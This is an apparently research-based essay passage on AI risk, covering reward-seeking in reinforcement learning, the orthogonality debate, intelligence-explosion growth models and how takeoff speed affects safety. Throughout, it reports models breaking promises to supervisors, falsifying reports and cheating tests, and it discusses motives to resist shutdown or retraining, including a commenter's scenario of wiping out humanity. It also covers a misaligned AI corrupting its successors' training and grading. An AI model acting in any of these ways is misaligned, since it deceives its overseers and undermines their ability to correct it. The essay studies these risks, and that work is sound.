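The next test was about honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and then couldn't finish its task without it. One copy had learned from the documents that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, while the other copy had learned the reverse.

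| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke its promise nearly as often before it had seen any of the documents, so the belief that honesty is rewarded accounted for most of the difference. Højmark and colleagues found a similar pattern in a test that gave the model a reason to falsify regulatory reports. If a system is honest mainly because it expects honesty to score well, we can't count on it to stay honest when it thinks nobody is scoring. The same is true of an official who takes bribes, but developers may be unintentionally strengthening this tendency in their models.

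The method passed most of its checks. It usually identified the right authority when the team had trained a model to please a known one, although it did less well with a model trained to please users. The average gap on one coding habit was 86 points in a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on its tests, compared with 33 in the original.

This is good evidence about one training run, but the trend was weaker on some of the coding tests, and a released model would also have had safety training. In December 2026, vigji tried to repeat the finding on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, but the effect didn't appear (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*). Reinforcement learning evidently doesn't always have this result.

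**Why reward-seeking might spread.** *Physics of RL* offers a toy model. On each attempt at a task, an AI either reasons about what will be rewarded or uses a trick specific to that task. The core of the model resembles an equation from evolutionary biology. If p is the share of attempts that use reward-seeking, then

change in p = k × p × (1 − p) × (average score with reward-seeking − average score without),

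where k sets how quickly training changes the AI. Reward-seeking spreads if it scores better. It can also start out level with the specific trick and win because the AI gets better at it faster.

If the model is right, more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. Working out what a grader wants is useful in almost any task, so practice on one can carry over to others. Suppose developers divide a fixed amount of training equally among ten kinds of task, and a fifth of what the AI learns about reward-seeking on each kind carries over to every other. On any one kind, reward-seeking gets 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 tasks' worth of practice, while a trick that works only on that kind gets 1. With a hundred kinds of task, reward-seeking gets 20.8 and the trick still gets 1.

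Van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research developed a more general framework, called Trait Selection Decomposition, in *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, 2026). It quantifies the separate pressures that make a trait more or less common during training, and they checked it against actual training runs. They hope that knowing which pressures make misaligned traits more common will help developers address the cause.

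Varied training could also favor habits other than reward-seeking. A commenter on *Physics of RL* points out that arithmetic carries over between tasks and has nothing to do with seeking reward. A general habit of working out what the user really wants might spread in the same way. But reward-seeking scores better than honest help when graders reward the wrong thing, so which habit training favors depends largely on how often graders make that mistake.

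The human starting point still has some influence. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes a rich-get-richer effect, in which the strategies a model tries first can determine what it learns. A model that starts with mostly decent human habits may therefore keep many of them. But in *Physics of RL*, enough variety can make reward-seeking dominant even if it is very rare at first, so a good start may not be enough on its own.

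### Two meanings of intelligence

Everything so far assumes that a mind can be extremely intelligent and still have bad goals. Müller and Cannon (2021) argue in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that the standard case for AI risk arrives at this assumption by using "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that AI will become superintelligent and escape human control requires general intelligence, the broad human kind, which includes the ability to ask whether a goal is worth having. The orthogonality thesis, that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, requires instrumental intelligence, only skill at choosing means to an end. The conclusion doesn't follow if the two premises use different senses, and Müller and Cannon think at least one premise is false if they use the same sense.

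Häggström published a defence of the standard argument the same year. The simplest reply is to use "intelligence" in the instrumental sense throughout. A system can win a war or deceive a government without evaluating whether its goal is worthwhile, so instrumental intelligence may be enough to escape control. Müller and Cannon accept that instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people design or use it badly, though they don't attribute this to superintelligence. They would have to show that such a system cannot gain the abilities that bring power.

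Another reply is that thinking about a goal doesn't have to change it. An AI that wanted to manipulate people would need to understand ethics rather well, but it could do so without becoming ethical, just as a historian can understand a religion without converting. If it considered adopting a better goal, it would presumably judge that option by the goal it already had.

Müller and Cannon may be right that nobody can be good at open-ended problems without being able to rethink their aims. If so, this also applies to human-derived minds. An enhanced person who could rethink everything might reason their way out of the affections that were supposed to make them safe. But they would at least start with those affections, and the aims a person reaches through reflection probably depend a good deal on what they cared about beforehand.

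### Would a designed mind end up doing nothing?

Menezes (2016), in *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually*, reverses the case for human-derived minds. He thinks evolved superintelligences would be the dangerous ones, while designed ones would eventually become harmless.

Menezes gives the example of a program that slides eight numbered tiles around a three-by-three grid. After n steps, it scores 100 − n if the tiles are in order and −n if they aren't. From his starting position, the shortest solution takes two steps and scores 98. But if the program can also rewrite its scoring rule so that every position scores infinity, no solution can score higher, so it rewrites the rule, leaves the tiles as they are and never acts again. Menezes argues that any designed superintelligence will eventually find a way to do this, because by definition it can defeat any protection its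 human designers devise.

Evolution selects against this way out, because a creature that made itself perfectly content and stopped acting would leave no descendants. Evolved minds therefore end up with a drive to persist, which he thinks would override everything else in a superintelligence. He also concludes, oddly, that protecting an AI's goals makes it more dangerous, because it stays active longer and has more time to start an evolutionary process of its own.

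The argument depends on which rule the program uses to evaluate the rewrite. Rewriting scores infinity under the new rule, but it scores −1 under the rule the program has when it decides, because it takes one step and leaves the tiles out of order. That is far worse than 98, so a program whose goal is to order the tiles would leave its scoring rule alone. Bostrom expects agents to protect their goals for this reason.

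Menezes's argument works better for an AI that cares about the score itself. A strong reward-seeker might well take over its own grading if it could, but it wouldn't necessarily be harmless afterwards. If it wanted high scores for as long as possible, it would have a reason to stop anyone from switching it off. One commenter on *Physics of RL* imagines it wiping out humanity first to make sure no one could.

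Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, tested what can happen when a model sets its own rewards by training a small language model on its own ratings, from 0 to 9, of its answers. The results varied widely across the 60 runs. Some versions professed love for the universe, some produced strings of hyphenated nonsense, and one praised its own answer as "a full Band 10/10". The models kept answering, but the set-up required them to, and a model this small can hardly plan to alter its goals, so the experiment is a weak test of what a superintelligence would do.

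The claim about evolved minds is also too strong. People use contraception, take vows of celibacy and die for causes because evolution gave them rough guides, such as hunger, lust and loneliness, instead of a single goal of persisting. Menezes himself describes these guides. An enhanced human would inherit them, and evolution would need many generations to eliminate people who put something else before survival.

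Menezes is right, though, that human origin brings self-interest along with sympathy. Most people want to stay alive for its own sake, and many want status or revenge. An AI with none of these drives would protect itself only when that served some other goal. Today's models may have picked up a wish to survive from human writing, and training could also give them one in other ways. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that anyone who takes reward-seeking seriously should also take seriously a wider family of motives that training might favour. One possible motive is to act in whatever way keeps training from changing you. An AI with that motive would have a drive to persist very like the one Menezes attributes to evolution, even though people had built it.

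## How fast AI capability could grow

The earlier comparison with embryo selection assumed that each generation of AI models takes six months and brings the same gain. Progress may be less steady, because AI systems can do some of the research that improves AI. A better model could make the next gain larger or bring it sooner, while a more intelligent child can't do either for about two decades.

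This is the feedback behind Good's 1965 argument that a machine better than people at designing machines could design a still better one. A series of improvements isn't enough to produce the explosion that Good thought would "unquestionably" follow. If the first machine has a capability of 1 and its successors reach 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, each machine improves on the last but none reaches 2. Good's argument also doesn't establish how long each step would take, and steps that took a century each wouldn't amount to an explosion.

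### Fast growth without jumps

Growth in AI capability can be both smooth and fast, so an intelligence explosion wouldn't require a sudden leap. In a post about a 2023 forecast by Tom Davidson, who then worked at Open Philanthropy, the blog Astral Codex Ten compares such growth to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep even though each point is barely higher than the points a millimetre away. Davidson expected AI to go from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs to 100 percent in about three years, and to become superintelligent within another year. His model didn't need a sudden breakthrough to produce this result. It put human-level AI at around 2043, which now looks late, but smooth growth could still be that fast.

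MIRI has long considered a jump more likely, because somebody might find an approach that works far better than today's. So far, progress has looked smooth. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests of AI models into an index. The highest score rose from 150.0 in August 2025 to 162.5 in June 2026, over seven record-setting releases, and the largest step was 3.2 points. An index like this can hide sudden gains in particular skills, such as hacking.

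### The growth equation

Let A stand for an AI system's capability. The usual model of the feedback is

rate of change of A = k × A^r,

where k sets the overall pace and r sets how much current capability affects further progress. It is easiest to see what r does by looking at doublings. When A doubles, the rate of change rises by a factor of 2^r, but the next doubling has to add twice as much. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before.

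| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Shape of growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 times | A straight line |
| 0.5 | 1.41 times | Faster than a straight line, slower than exponential |
| 1 | The same | Exponential |
| 1.39 | 0.76 times | Infinite by a particular date |
| 2 | 0.5 times | Infinite by a particular date |

If r is between 0 and 1, capability keeps rising, but by a smaller percentage each year. If r is above 1, doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. Mathematicians call the date when this happens a singularity. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects capability to become infinite. The equation could describe a long stretch of growth, but it would stop being accurate before the singularity, just as bacteria stop multiplying exponentially when they run out of food.

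Economists have a way to work out r. In a model that Charles Jones introduced in 1995,

rate of change of A = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β),

where L is the amount of research labour and δ is how productive each researcher is. The other two symbols stand for the two drags on research. One is duplicated effort, which λ measures. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast. The other is that ideas get harder to find, which β measures. If β is 1 and the number of researchers stays the same, every doubling takes twice as long as the last.

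Suppose AI does all the research, on a fixed stock of computers. If A measures software efficiency, doubling A lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers, so L grows in proportion to A. Putting this into Jones's equation gives A the exponent 1 + λ − β, which is r. Progress speeds up if λ is larger than β, meaning that the extra labour speeds up research more than the increasing difficulty of finding ideas slows it down.

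This is an explosion in the number of researchers, not in their intelligence. Ord regards it as roughly a lower limit, because AI researchers could also work on making their successors smarter whenever that was the better option.

### Improvement comes in rounds

The equation treats improvement as continuous, as if an AI could use every tiny gain immediately. Ord argues that this is misleading, because somebody has to build and train an improved system before it can help with the next one. He compares the process to feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps of that duration, whereas a step in AI improvement can take months or years.

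Suppose each round takes six months and adds A² to capability, A. Starting from 1, capability rises to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806, then to about 3.3 million after two and a half years. The continuous equation with the same numbers reaches infinity after six months, when the version with rounds has only reached 2.

Bigger gains per round can't close this gap, because if rounds have a minimum length, only finitely many can happen before any given date, and each adds a finite amount. A vertical rise is possible only if the rounds keep getting shorter quickly enough. If they take 1 year, then 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, all of them are over within two years. If they shrink more slowly, to 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, about 12,000 fit into ten years, but the number completed by any date is still finite.

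Ord's Singularity Theorem makes this exact. Capability becomes infinite by a finite date if and only if both of these conditions hold:

1. The lengths of all the rounds add up to a finite time.
2. The gains from all the rounds add up to infinity.

Meeting one condition by a wide margin doesn't make up for failing the other. If the nth round takes 1/n years, there is no singularity even if each round multiplies A by 2^A, which is an enormous gain. If the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years instead, a gain of 1/n per round is enough to produce one.

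Nobody could detect the difference between those two schedules in a real company. Ord concludes that measurements over a limited period can't prove that a singularity is coming or rule one out. Even if capability grew by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after, and the pattern continued, capability would still be finite at every date. Ord argues that when improvement comes in rounds, strong feedback normally produces growth that is faster than exponential but finite at every date, which is a rare special case in the continuous equation.

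### When the rounds stop getting shorter

Ord takes a simple example from Ray Solomonoff, a computer scientist who published it in 1985. Computing speed had been doubling every couple of years. Suppose AI took over the research behind those doublings, and the first one took two years. The AI researchers would then run twice as fast, so the next doubling would take one year, the one after that six months, and so on:

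2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years.

If computers took two years to double in speed, and each later doubling took half as long as the one before, they would be infinitely fast after four years. But factories need time to make new chips, however quickly someone designs them. If no doubling can take less than a month, the first five take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, which makes computers 32 times as fast after 46.5 months, or nearly 3.9 years. The sixth doubling would have taken about three weeks, but it and every later doubling take a month each.

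| Shortest possible doubling | Gain after 3 years | Gain after 4 years | Gain after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum | 4-fold | Infinite | – |
| One month | 4-fold | 64-fold | 262,144-fold |
| Three months | 4-fold | 32-fold | 512-fold |

If each round takes at least one month, there is no singularity, but growth is still fast. Raising the minimum to three months makes little difference by year 4 but makes the gain by year 5 about 500 times smaller. Forecasting an explosion therefore depends on knowing how short the rounds can get, and Ord suggests requiring AI companies to report how long theirs take.

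He thinks that some minimum is very likely. Developing a new generation of chip-making machines takes decades, designing a better training process takes months, and changing the software around a model can take seconds. The quickest of these loops would soon run out of improvements if nothing else changed. Assuming that each round raises capability by the same percentage, he expects an explosion to go through four phases:

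1. People do the research, and capability grows exponentially at a human pace.
2. AI does more and more of the work, the rounds get shorter, and the growth rate itself rises.
3. The rounds reach their minimum length. Growth is exponential again, but much faster than before.
4. Capability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

The same mathematics applies to biological intelligence. Enhanced people who kept inventing better ways to enhance their children could go through the same four phases, but if each round took 25 years, five doublings would take 125 years. Whether an intelligence is artificial or biological matters here because it helps set the minimum length of a round.

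### How strong is the feedback?

The best available estimates of r come from data on past AI research. Chan and colleagues take them from a 2025 analysis by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who looked at how quickly software improved in three subfields as the number of researchers grew. In these estimates, r is λ divided by β instead of 1 + λ − β. The two formulas usually give different values, but both are above 1 exactly when λ is larger than β.

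The central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, so progress would speed up in all three subfields. But the uncertainty is large. The 90 percent intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, and only the last lies entirely above 1.

On average, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so r is about 1.39 by either definition. Each doubling then takes 76 percent as long as the one before. Chan and colleagues assume that the first doubling after full automation takes 4.5 months, roughly the current pace for software. Nine doublings would then take about 17 months, with the ninth taking two weeks. By that point, progress would be more than ten times as fast as today.

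The figure for λ looks suspiciously high. If λ is 1.40, doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas duplicated effort should make it less than twice as fast. One possible explanation is that computing power was also growing rapidly during the period. Chan and colleagues warn that gains attributed to researchers in the estimates may have come from better hardware.

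Lowering λ to 1 while keeping the ratio at 1.39 would only delay the tenfold speed-up from 17 months to about 23. But if hardware inflated the ratio, r could be below 1, in which case there would be no explosion. Other errors could make the estimates too low. For example, most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's initial training.

The projection also leaves out Ord's rounds. Training a leading model can take three months or more. At ten times today's pace, software efficiency would double about every two weeks, so a company that improved its models only through three-month training runs would need each run to produce a model about 100 times as efficient as the last. That seems unlikely. To keep up that pace, AI researchers would probably have to improve existing models between runs or make the runs much shorter.

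### Has progress already sped up?

AI companies aren't yet close to fully automating their research, but AI does much more of it than it did a year ago. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's approved code written by AI rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026. Between March and August 2026, the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 to 26 percent.

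It is harder to say how much this speeds up the research. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, cites two self-reported estimates of how productive AI makes researchers, one of about four times as productive and one of about two times. Both sources urge a lot of caution. Anthropic says each contributor now merges eight times as much code per day as before AI. An entry in METR's *Notes* argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies coding agents have more than doubled how much a researcher gets done.

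The most detailed evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small METR team spent eleven weeks at the company, looking at internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, which would mean that AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

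The result depends a good deal on the analysis. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other ways of handling the tests give figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Many of the tests have clear answers, which real research often lacks. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the 80 percent.

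Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. But it may not compound. A doubled pace could be the start of explosive growth or a one-off improvement that leaves progress steady at a higher speed.

The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, makes a good case that the speedup was a one-off. OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which developers train with reinforcement learning to work through problems before they answer. Coding agents weren't yet good enough to explain that doubling. Anthropic's progress didn't speed up until late 2025, so it may have got the same benefit from reinforcement learning a year later. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*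 (2026) partly fits this explanation, finding strong evidence that reasoning models drove an acceleration in three of four measures of capability.

Pretraining loss is a measure of progress that leaves out reinforcement learning. It measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, after the initial stage of training in which it learns to predict text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist published this figure for models going back to GPT-3.5 and argued that it is the key to understanding progress in AI. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. These showed loss falling by 0.022 per year until February 2026 and by 0.156 per year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

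Nostalgebraist's explanation can't account for this, but another one can, and it doesn't involve AIs doing research. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. The model that came out around March 2026 benefited from two years of human research at once, and the company then had spare computing power. A backlog of research may not be enough to explain the change, though, because at the new rate, loss would fall as much in about 3.4 months as it would have in two years at the earlier average rate. However, that average includes the two years when scaling failed, and the spare computing power may have helped a lot.

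Loss is also an imperfect guide to capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, which loss doesn't measure, as *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) also stresses. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two indices of capability don't show the sharp break that OpenAI's loss does. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use a longer answer.

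Progress has therefore very probably sped up, and AI has probably contributed. The evidence that each speed-up is causing the next is much weaker.

### Would computing power run out?

AI research needs ideas and experiments to test them. Automating the researchers gives a company many more ideas but no more computers to run experiments on. How much this helps depends on how easily one input can replace the other, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, careful planning can make up for a shortage of experiments, but if it is below 1, the shortage caps progress however much the researchers plan.

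A standard formula is

research effort = (½ × C^s + ½ × L^s)^(1/s), where s = (σ − 1)/σ.

C is computing power for experiments, L is research labour, and the halves mean the two matter equally at the start. Suppose a company has 1 unit of each and then gets 1,000 times as much labour but no extra computing power.

| σ | Increase in research effort | Limit with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 330-fold | None |
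| 0.67 | 3.8-fold | 4-fold |
| 0.1 | 1.08-fold | 1.08-fold |

Davidson used the middle value in his 2023 forecast because it seemed typical of similar parts of the economy. The other two come from, or are close to, estimates in Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which studied OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to staff during those years, and the companies used much more of it per employee. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the strength of that response.

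Their estimate was 2.58 when they counted raw computing power. But an experiment may be informative only if it is nearly as large as the models a company is trying to build, and those models have grown enormously. When they instead counted how many experiments of that size a company could run, the estimate was −0.10. Negative values are impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

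Under the first result, an explosion requires only that λ is larger than β, as before. Under the second, it requires ideas to get easier to find as software improves, so that even a fixed number of human researchers could set one off. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible. More efficient software wouldn't help either, because it reduces the compute needed for experiments and for full-sized models by the same proportion.

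Neither estimate is reliable. Both rest on 27 yearly observations, and Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for how much computing power each company used for research. They assumed it was always a third of what the company used for training, because that was the reported ratio at OpenAI in 2024. The number of large experiments therefore never changes in their data, which is a serious weakness in an estimate of what happens when that number changes.

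METR's assessment provides a rough check on σ. If σ were 0.1, no amount of extra labour could speed up research by more than 8 percent, so σ must be higher if AI labour did help to double Anthropic's pace. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, similarly argues that the assessment rules out the strongest views about bottlenecks, since the growth of computing power hadn't accelerated.

A value of 0.67 fits the evidence much better. With that value, about six times as much labour would double research effort, but no increase in labour could more than quadruple it. A company's pace of research could therefore double, after which each further improvement in its AI researchers would help less. Davidson thinks the most plausible kind of computing shortage was always one that starts to limit progress later, and he considers an intelligence explosion far from inevitable.

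### Data, training runs and new ideas

A shortage of data could also slow progress. Chan and colleagues expect that after 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to sustain even the current pace. Models can instead learn from their own attempts at tasks where a computer can check the result, such as mathematics and programming. AI research is fairly well suited to this because an AI can change a training process and measure whether the change helped, whereas in biology it might have to wait weeks for cells to grow.

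Long training runs are the clearest example of a minimum round length, but nobody has good evidence about how much shorter they could get. Their length also depends partly on computing power, since a company with more chips could finish a run of a given size sooner.

Finally, AI may be unable to do some of the work of AI research. By Amdahl's law, if people still had to do even a small share of it at their old speed, that would limit how much faster research could go. We have little data on which tasks would remain, but coming up with good new methods is an obvious candidate. Early evidence from 2026 suggests that AI agents can do the engineering but struggle with other critical parts of the research.

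Prime Intellect had several models work on an AI research problem without internet access and found that none of them produced a fundamentally new method. The ingredients that worked best all resembled ones in the existing literature. Yet models can already carry out a lot of research on their own once they know what to do. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol handled the later training of a smaller model, Luna, from a rather vague instruction.

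This is a real limitation, but it may not slow progress much. Genewein and colleagues attribute most past improvement in AI software to many small changes rather than a few breakthroughs. AI systems that can't think of the next breakthrough might still find thousands of small improvements. Models have also been improving quickly.

A shortage of computing power for experiments is the best supported of these bottlenecks. There is a clear reason to expect it, and one of the two attempts to measure it found that it would prevent an explosion. The evidence that AI can't invent new methods is more direct, but it describes particular models. The next generation might do much better at this, but it wouldn't give a company any more chips. None of this shows when the shortage would start to matter. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) emphasises that METR saw no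 bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns at Anthropic that would stop progress from accelerating further.

### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that self-improving AI probably won't quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He thinks Chalmers and Bostrom, who have defended the singularity hypothesis, haven't supported their assumptions about growth well enough. Genewein and colleagues cite him when they call sustained hyperbolic growth, the kind that leads to a singularity, "a strong assumption".

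Thorstad starts from the principle that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, and this claim is certainly extraordinary. If software efficiency doubles every 4.5 months today, a year at ten times that pace would make software about 100 million times as efficient. Some direct evidence of faster progress has appeared since he wrote, but the doubling of pace it suggests is disputed and far short of a tenfold increase.

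Thorstad also argues that good ideas become harder to find. In the standard example, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in 2020 that keeping up the regular doubling of chip density took 18 times as much research effort as in the early 1970s. This supports Thorstad less than it seems to, because chip density doubled about 20 times in that period, so each doubling raised the effort required by only about 16 percent. If each doubling had also doubled the number of researchers, as it might with AI, there would have been far more researchers than needed to speed up progress. This comparison favors an intelligence explosion, because Bloom and colleagues counted spending on equipment as well as researchers, and extra AI researchers wouldn't bring extra equipment. Still, ideas can get harder to find without progress slowing down, if the workforce grows fast enough.

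Bottlenecks and physical limits are two more of his reasons for doubt. He may well be right that a few slow steps would hold up everything else, although AI's recent contribution to research suggests they haven't yet. Physical limits guarantee that growth will eventually stop, but Ord replies that it could be explosive for a long time first.

Thorstad's remaining objection is that enormous increases in computing power have brought only modest, steady gains in ability. In chess, for example, programs' ratings have risen roughly in a straight line while computers improved exponentially. Ord points out that chess ratings are logarithmic. Every 400 points multiply a player's odds of winning by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. This doesn't prove that intelligence grows exponentially, but it makes the steady rise in ratings poor evidence against exponential growth.

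Thorstad makes a strong case against growth that stays hyperbolic through many doublings, but a weaker one against a shorter burst that fits several years of progress into one year. Such a burst doesn't require r to be above 1. Davidson expects full automation to make progress two or three times as fast, even if progress never accelerates after that. Ord considers a constant tenfold speed-up, which would bring a decade of progress every year without changing the shape of the growth curve.

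## How the speed of growth changes the risk

If a decade of AI progress took one year, people would have a tenth of the usual time to find and fix whatever went wrong. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* compares this to driving. At 100 kilometres per hour, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react travels about 42 metres before touching the brake, and better brakes can't shorten that part of the stopping distance.

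The argument has four premises:

1. Advanced AI may bring very rapid changes in AI itself, in other technologies and in society.
2. People need time to make considered choices, so faster change gives them less control.
3. Events could become so fast that people play almost no part in them.
4. If people have no continuing part in choosing the future, it will probably be bad by human standards.

The fourth premise is the weakest, because an AI with good goals might make good decisions without us, however quickly it made them. Speed is dangerous mainly because it removes the chance to correct a mind whose goals are bad. Speed therefore matters most at the last of the four steps towards catastrophe, when people fail to fix the problem before the mind is too powerful to stop.

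AI Impacts lists several objections, including that the argument seems to support worrying about a wide range of technologies. Railways and the telegraph also sped things up, and people adapted. A misaligned AI, however, might resist attempts to fix it, unlike a railway. Another objection is that deliberate steering may have little to do with why civilisations survive. That could be true, since people have got through many crises by trial and error, but this takes time and works only if people can survive the errors.

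Growing quickly is different from acting quickly. An emulation that ran at 100 times human speed would be hard to supervise even if it never became more capable. Most of the arguments below are about growth.

### Learning from weaker systems

Developers can find a fault in a weak system while the fault is still easy to fix. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes how the company allowed limited internal use of a model trained to work on long tasks, and the model failed in ways that no existing test had caught. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, improved the model's training and monitoring, and then restored limited access. It could do this because the model wasn't capable enough to do lasting damage in the meantime.

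Ord warns that AI-driven research could make the jumps between releases larger, so society never gets to learn from systems of intermediate power. A developer might go straight from a model that couldn't cause a catastrophe to one that could, and have only the tests it wrote for the first.

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research argues in *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work* that the pace of growth also affects who does the safety work. If growth is fast, the danger never looks much more obvious than it did when he wrote, and people who already worry about catastrophe do most of the alignment research. If growth is slow, many alignment problems first appear in systems that can't cause a catastrophe. Companies then work on these problems for ordinary commercial reasons, and the people who worry about catastrophe can concentrate on what the companies are likely to miss.

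So far, events look more like his slow case. Agents have broken out of test environments but could not take over much, and companies have put real effort into stopping them. But growth could still speed up before anyone has dealt with the harder problems.

### Safety work that falls behind

Cotton-Barratt and Ord, in an essay for Oxford's former Future of Humanity Institute, point out that safety researchers who don't yet know what form advanced AI will take may work on the wrong problems. If AI took years or decades to go from roughly human level to far beyond it, researchers could study the actual systems, which might make their work several times more valuable. Concern would also spread through society, and perhaps hundreds of times as much work would go into safety.

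Those multipliers are guesses, but they suggest that people who can influence the pace should try to slow it down, while safety researchers should prepare for fast growth. Fewer people would have time to help if growth were fast, so each contribution would matter more.

Physical constraints make some defences slower than the threats they address. Chan and colleagues give the example of viruses and vaccines. AI could speed up the design of both, but a virus copies itself and spreads without help, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to each person. If AI cut the design time for each from a year to a week, the virus would be almost ready to use, but most people would still have to wait months for the vaccine.

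Attack and defence are more evenly matched in computing, where both can be software. But Chan and colleagues note that human procedures can still slow defenders down. An AI might write a security patch in minutes, but a hospital might then take three weeks to get permission to install it.

### A widening lead

Ord expects faster growth to widen the gap between the leading AI system and a rival that is a few months behind. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate from May 2026 that the best open models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by four months. If capability doubles every year, a four-month lead makes the leader 1.26 times as capable as its rival. The same lead makes the leader 2.5 times as capable if capability doubles every three months, and 16 times as capable if it doubles every month.

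Chan and colleagues argue that checks on power within and between countries work only while nobody can vastly outthink everyone else. A government might turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one. A rival that saw this coming would have a reason to attack first, so a widening lead could cause a war before the government used it.

The gap also matters if the leading AI is misaligned. Other AI systems of similar ability might help people contain it, much as 49 decent enhanced people could probably contain one who turned out to be dangerous. Those systems would help much less against an AI 16 times as capable as they are. Theft or publication could close the gap, but would also give more people access to dangerous systems.

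### Faults that pass to successors

Ord points out that a misaligned AI doing AI research could deliberately corrupt every system that comes after it. It might choose its successor's training data, write the program that grades the successor and report the test results. Chan and colleagues add that as people do less of the research, they lose opportunities to notice problems and the expertise to fix them.

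When new AIs arrive faster, more of them can inherit a hidden flaw before reviewers find it. If reviewers take six months to find the flaw and a new AI arrives every six months, one successor may have inherited it. If a new AI arrives every two weeks, 13 may have, and the later ones may be better at hiding it. To get rid of the flaw, the company would have to go back 13 generations, which it might refuse to do while racing competitors.

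Enhanced parents can pass on a harmful genetic variant too, but only about once every 25 years.

### The ratio of growth to response

These dangers mostly depend on how much capability grows while people are dealing with a problem. If capability doubles every D months and a safeguard takes T months to build, then

growth during the response = 2^(T/D).

| Doubling time | Growth while people build a 12-month safeguard |
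|---|---|
| 12 months | 2-fold |
| 4.5 months (roughly the current pace for software efficiency) | 6-fold |
| 3 months | 16-fold |
| 1 month | 4,096-fold |

A 4,096-fold rise in software efficiency would let people run more copies of a model, but the copies would not necessarily be cleverer. Capability might also reach a ceiling before efficiency rises that far. Still, a safeguard designed for one copy could easily fail against thousands.

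How much capability grows before a safeguard is ready depends only on the ratio of the time people need to build the safeguard (T) to the time capability takes to double (D). If both are a month, capability doubles before the safeguard is ready, just as it does if both are a year. Slow growth can also be dangerous if the response is even slower. If a law takes ten years to pass and capability doubles every two years, capability will be 32 times as high when the law takes effect.

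Faster growth also leaves less time to act on a warning. AI Impacts quotes Carlsmith's observation that if little time passes between the first serious warnings and highly capable agents, the warnings can't do much to change research and decisions. Suppose the first clear warning comes from a system with an eighth of the capability needed for a catastrophe. The remaining three doublings would take three years if each took 12 months, but three months if each took one. At 4.5 months per doubling, they would take 13.5 months, so a safeguard that takes 12 months to prepare would be ready in time only if people started within six weeks.

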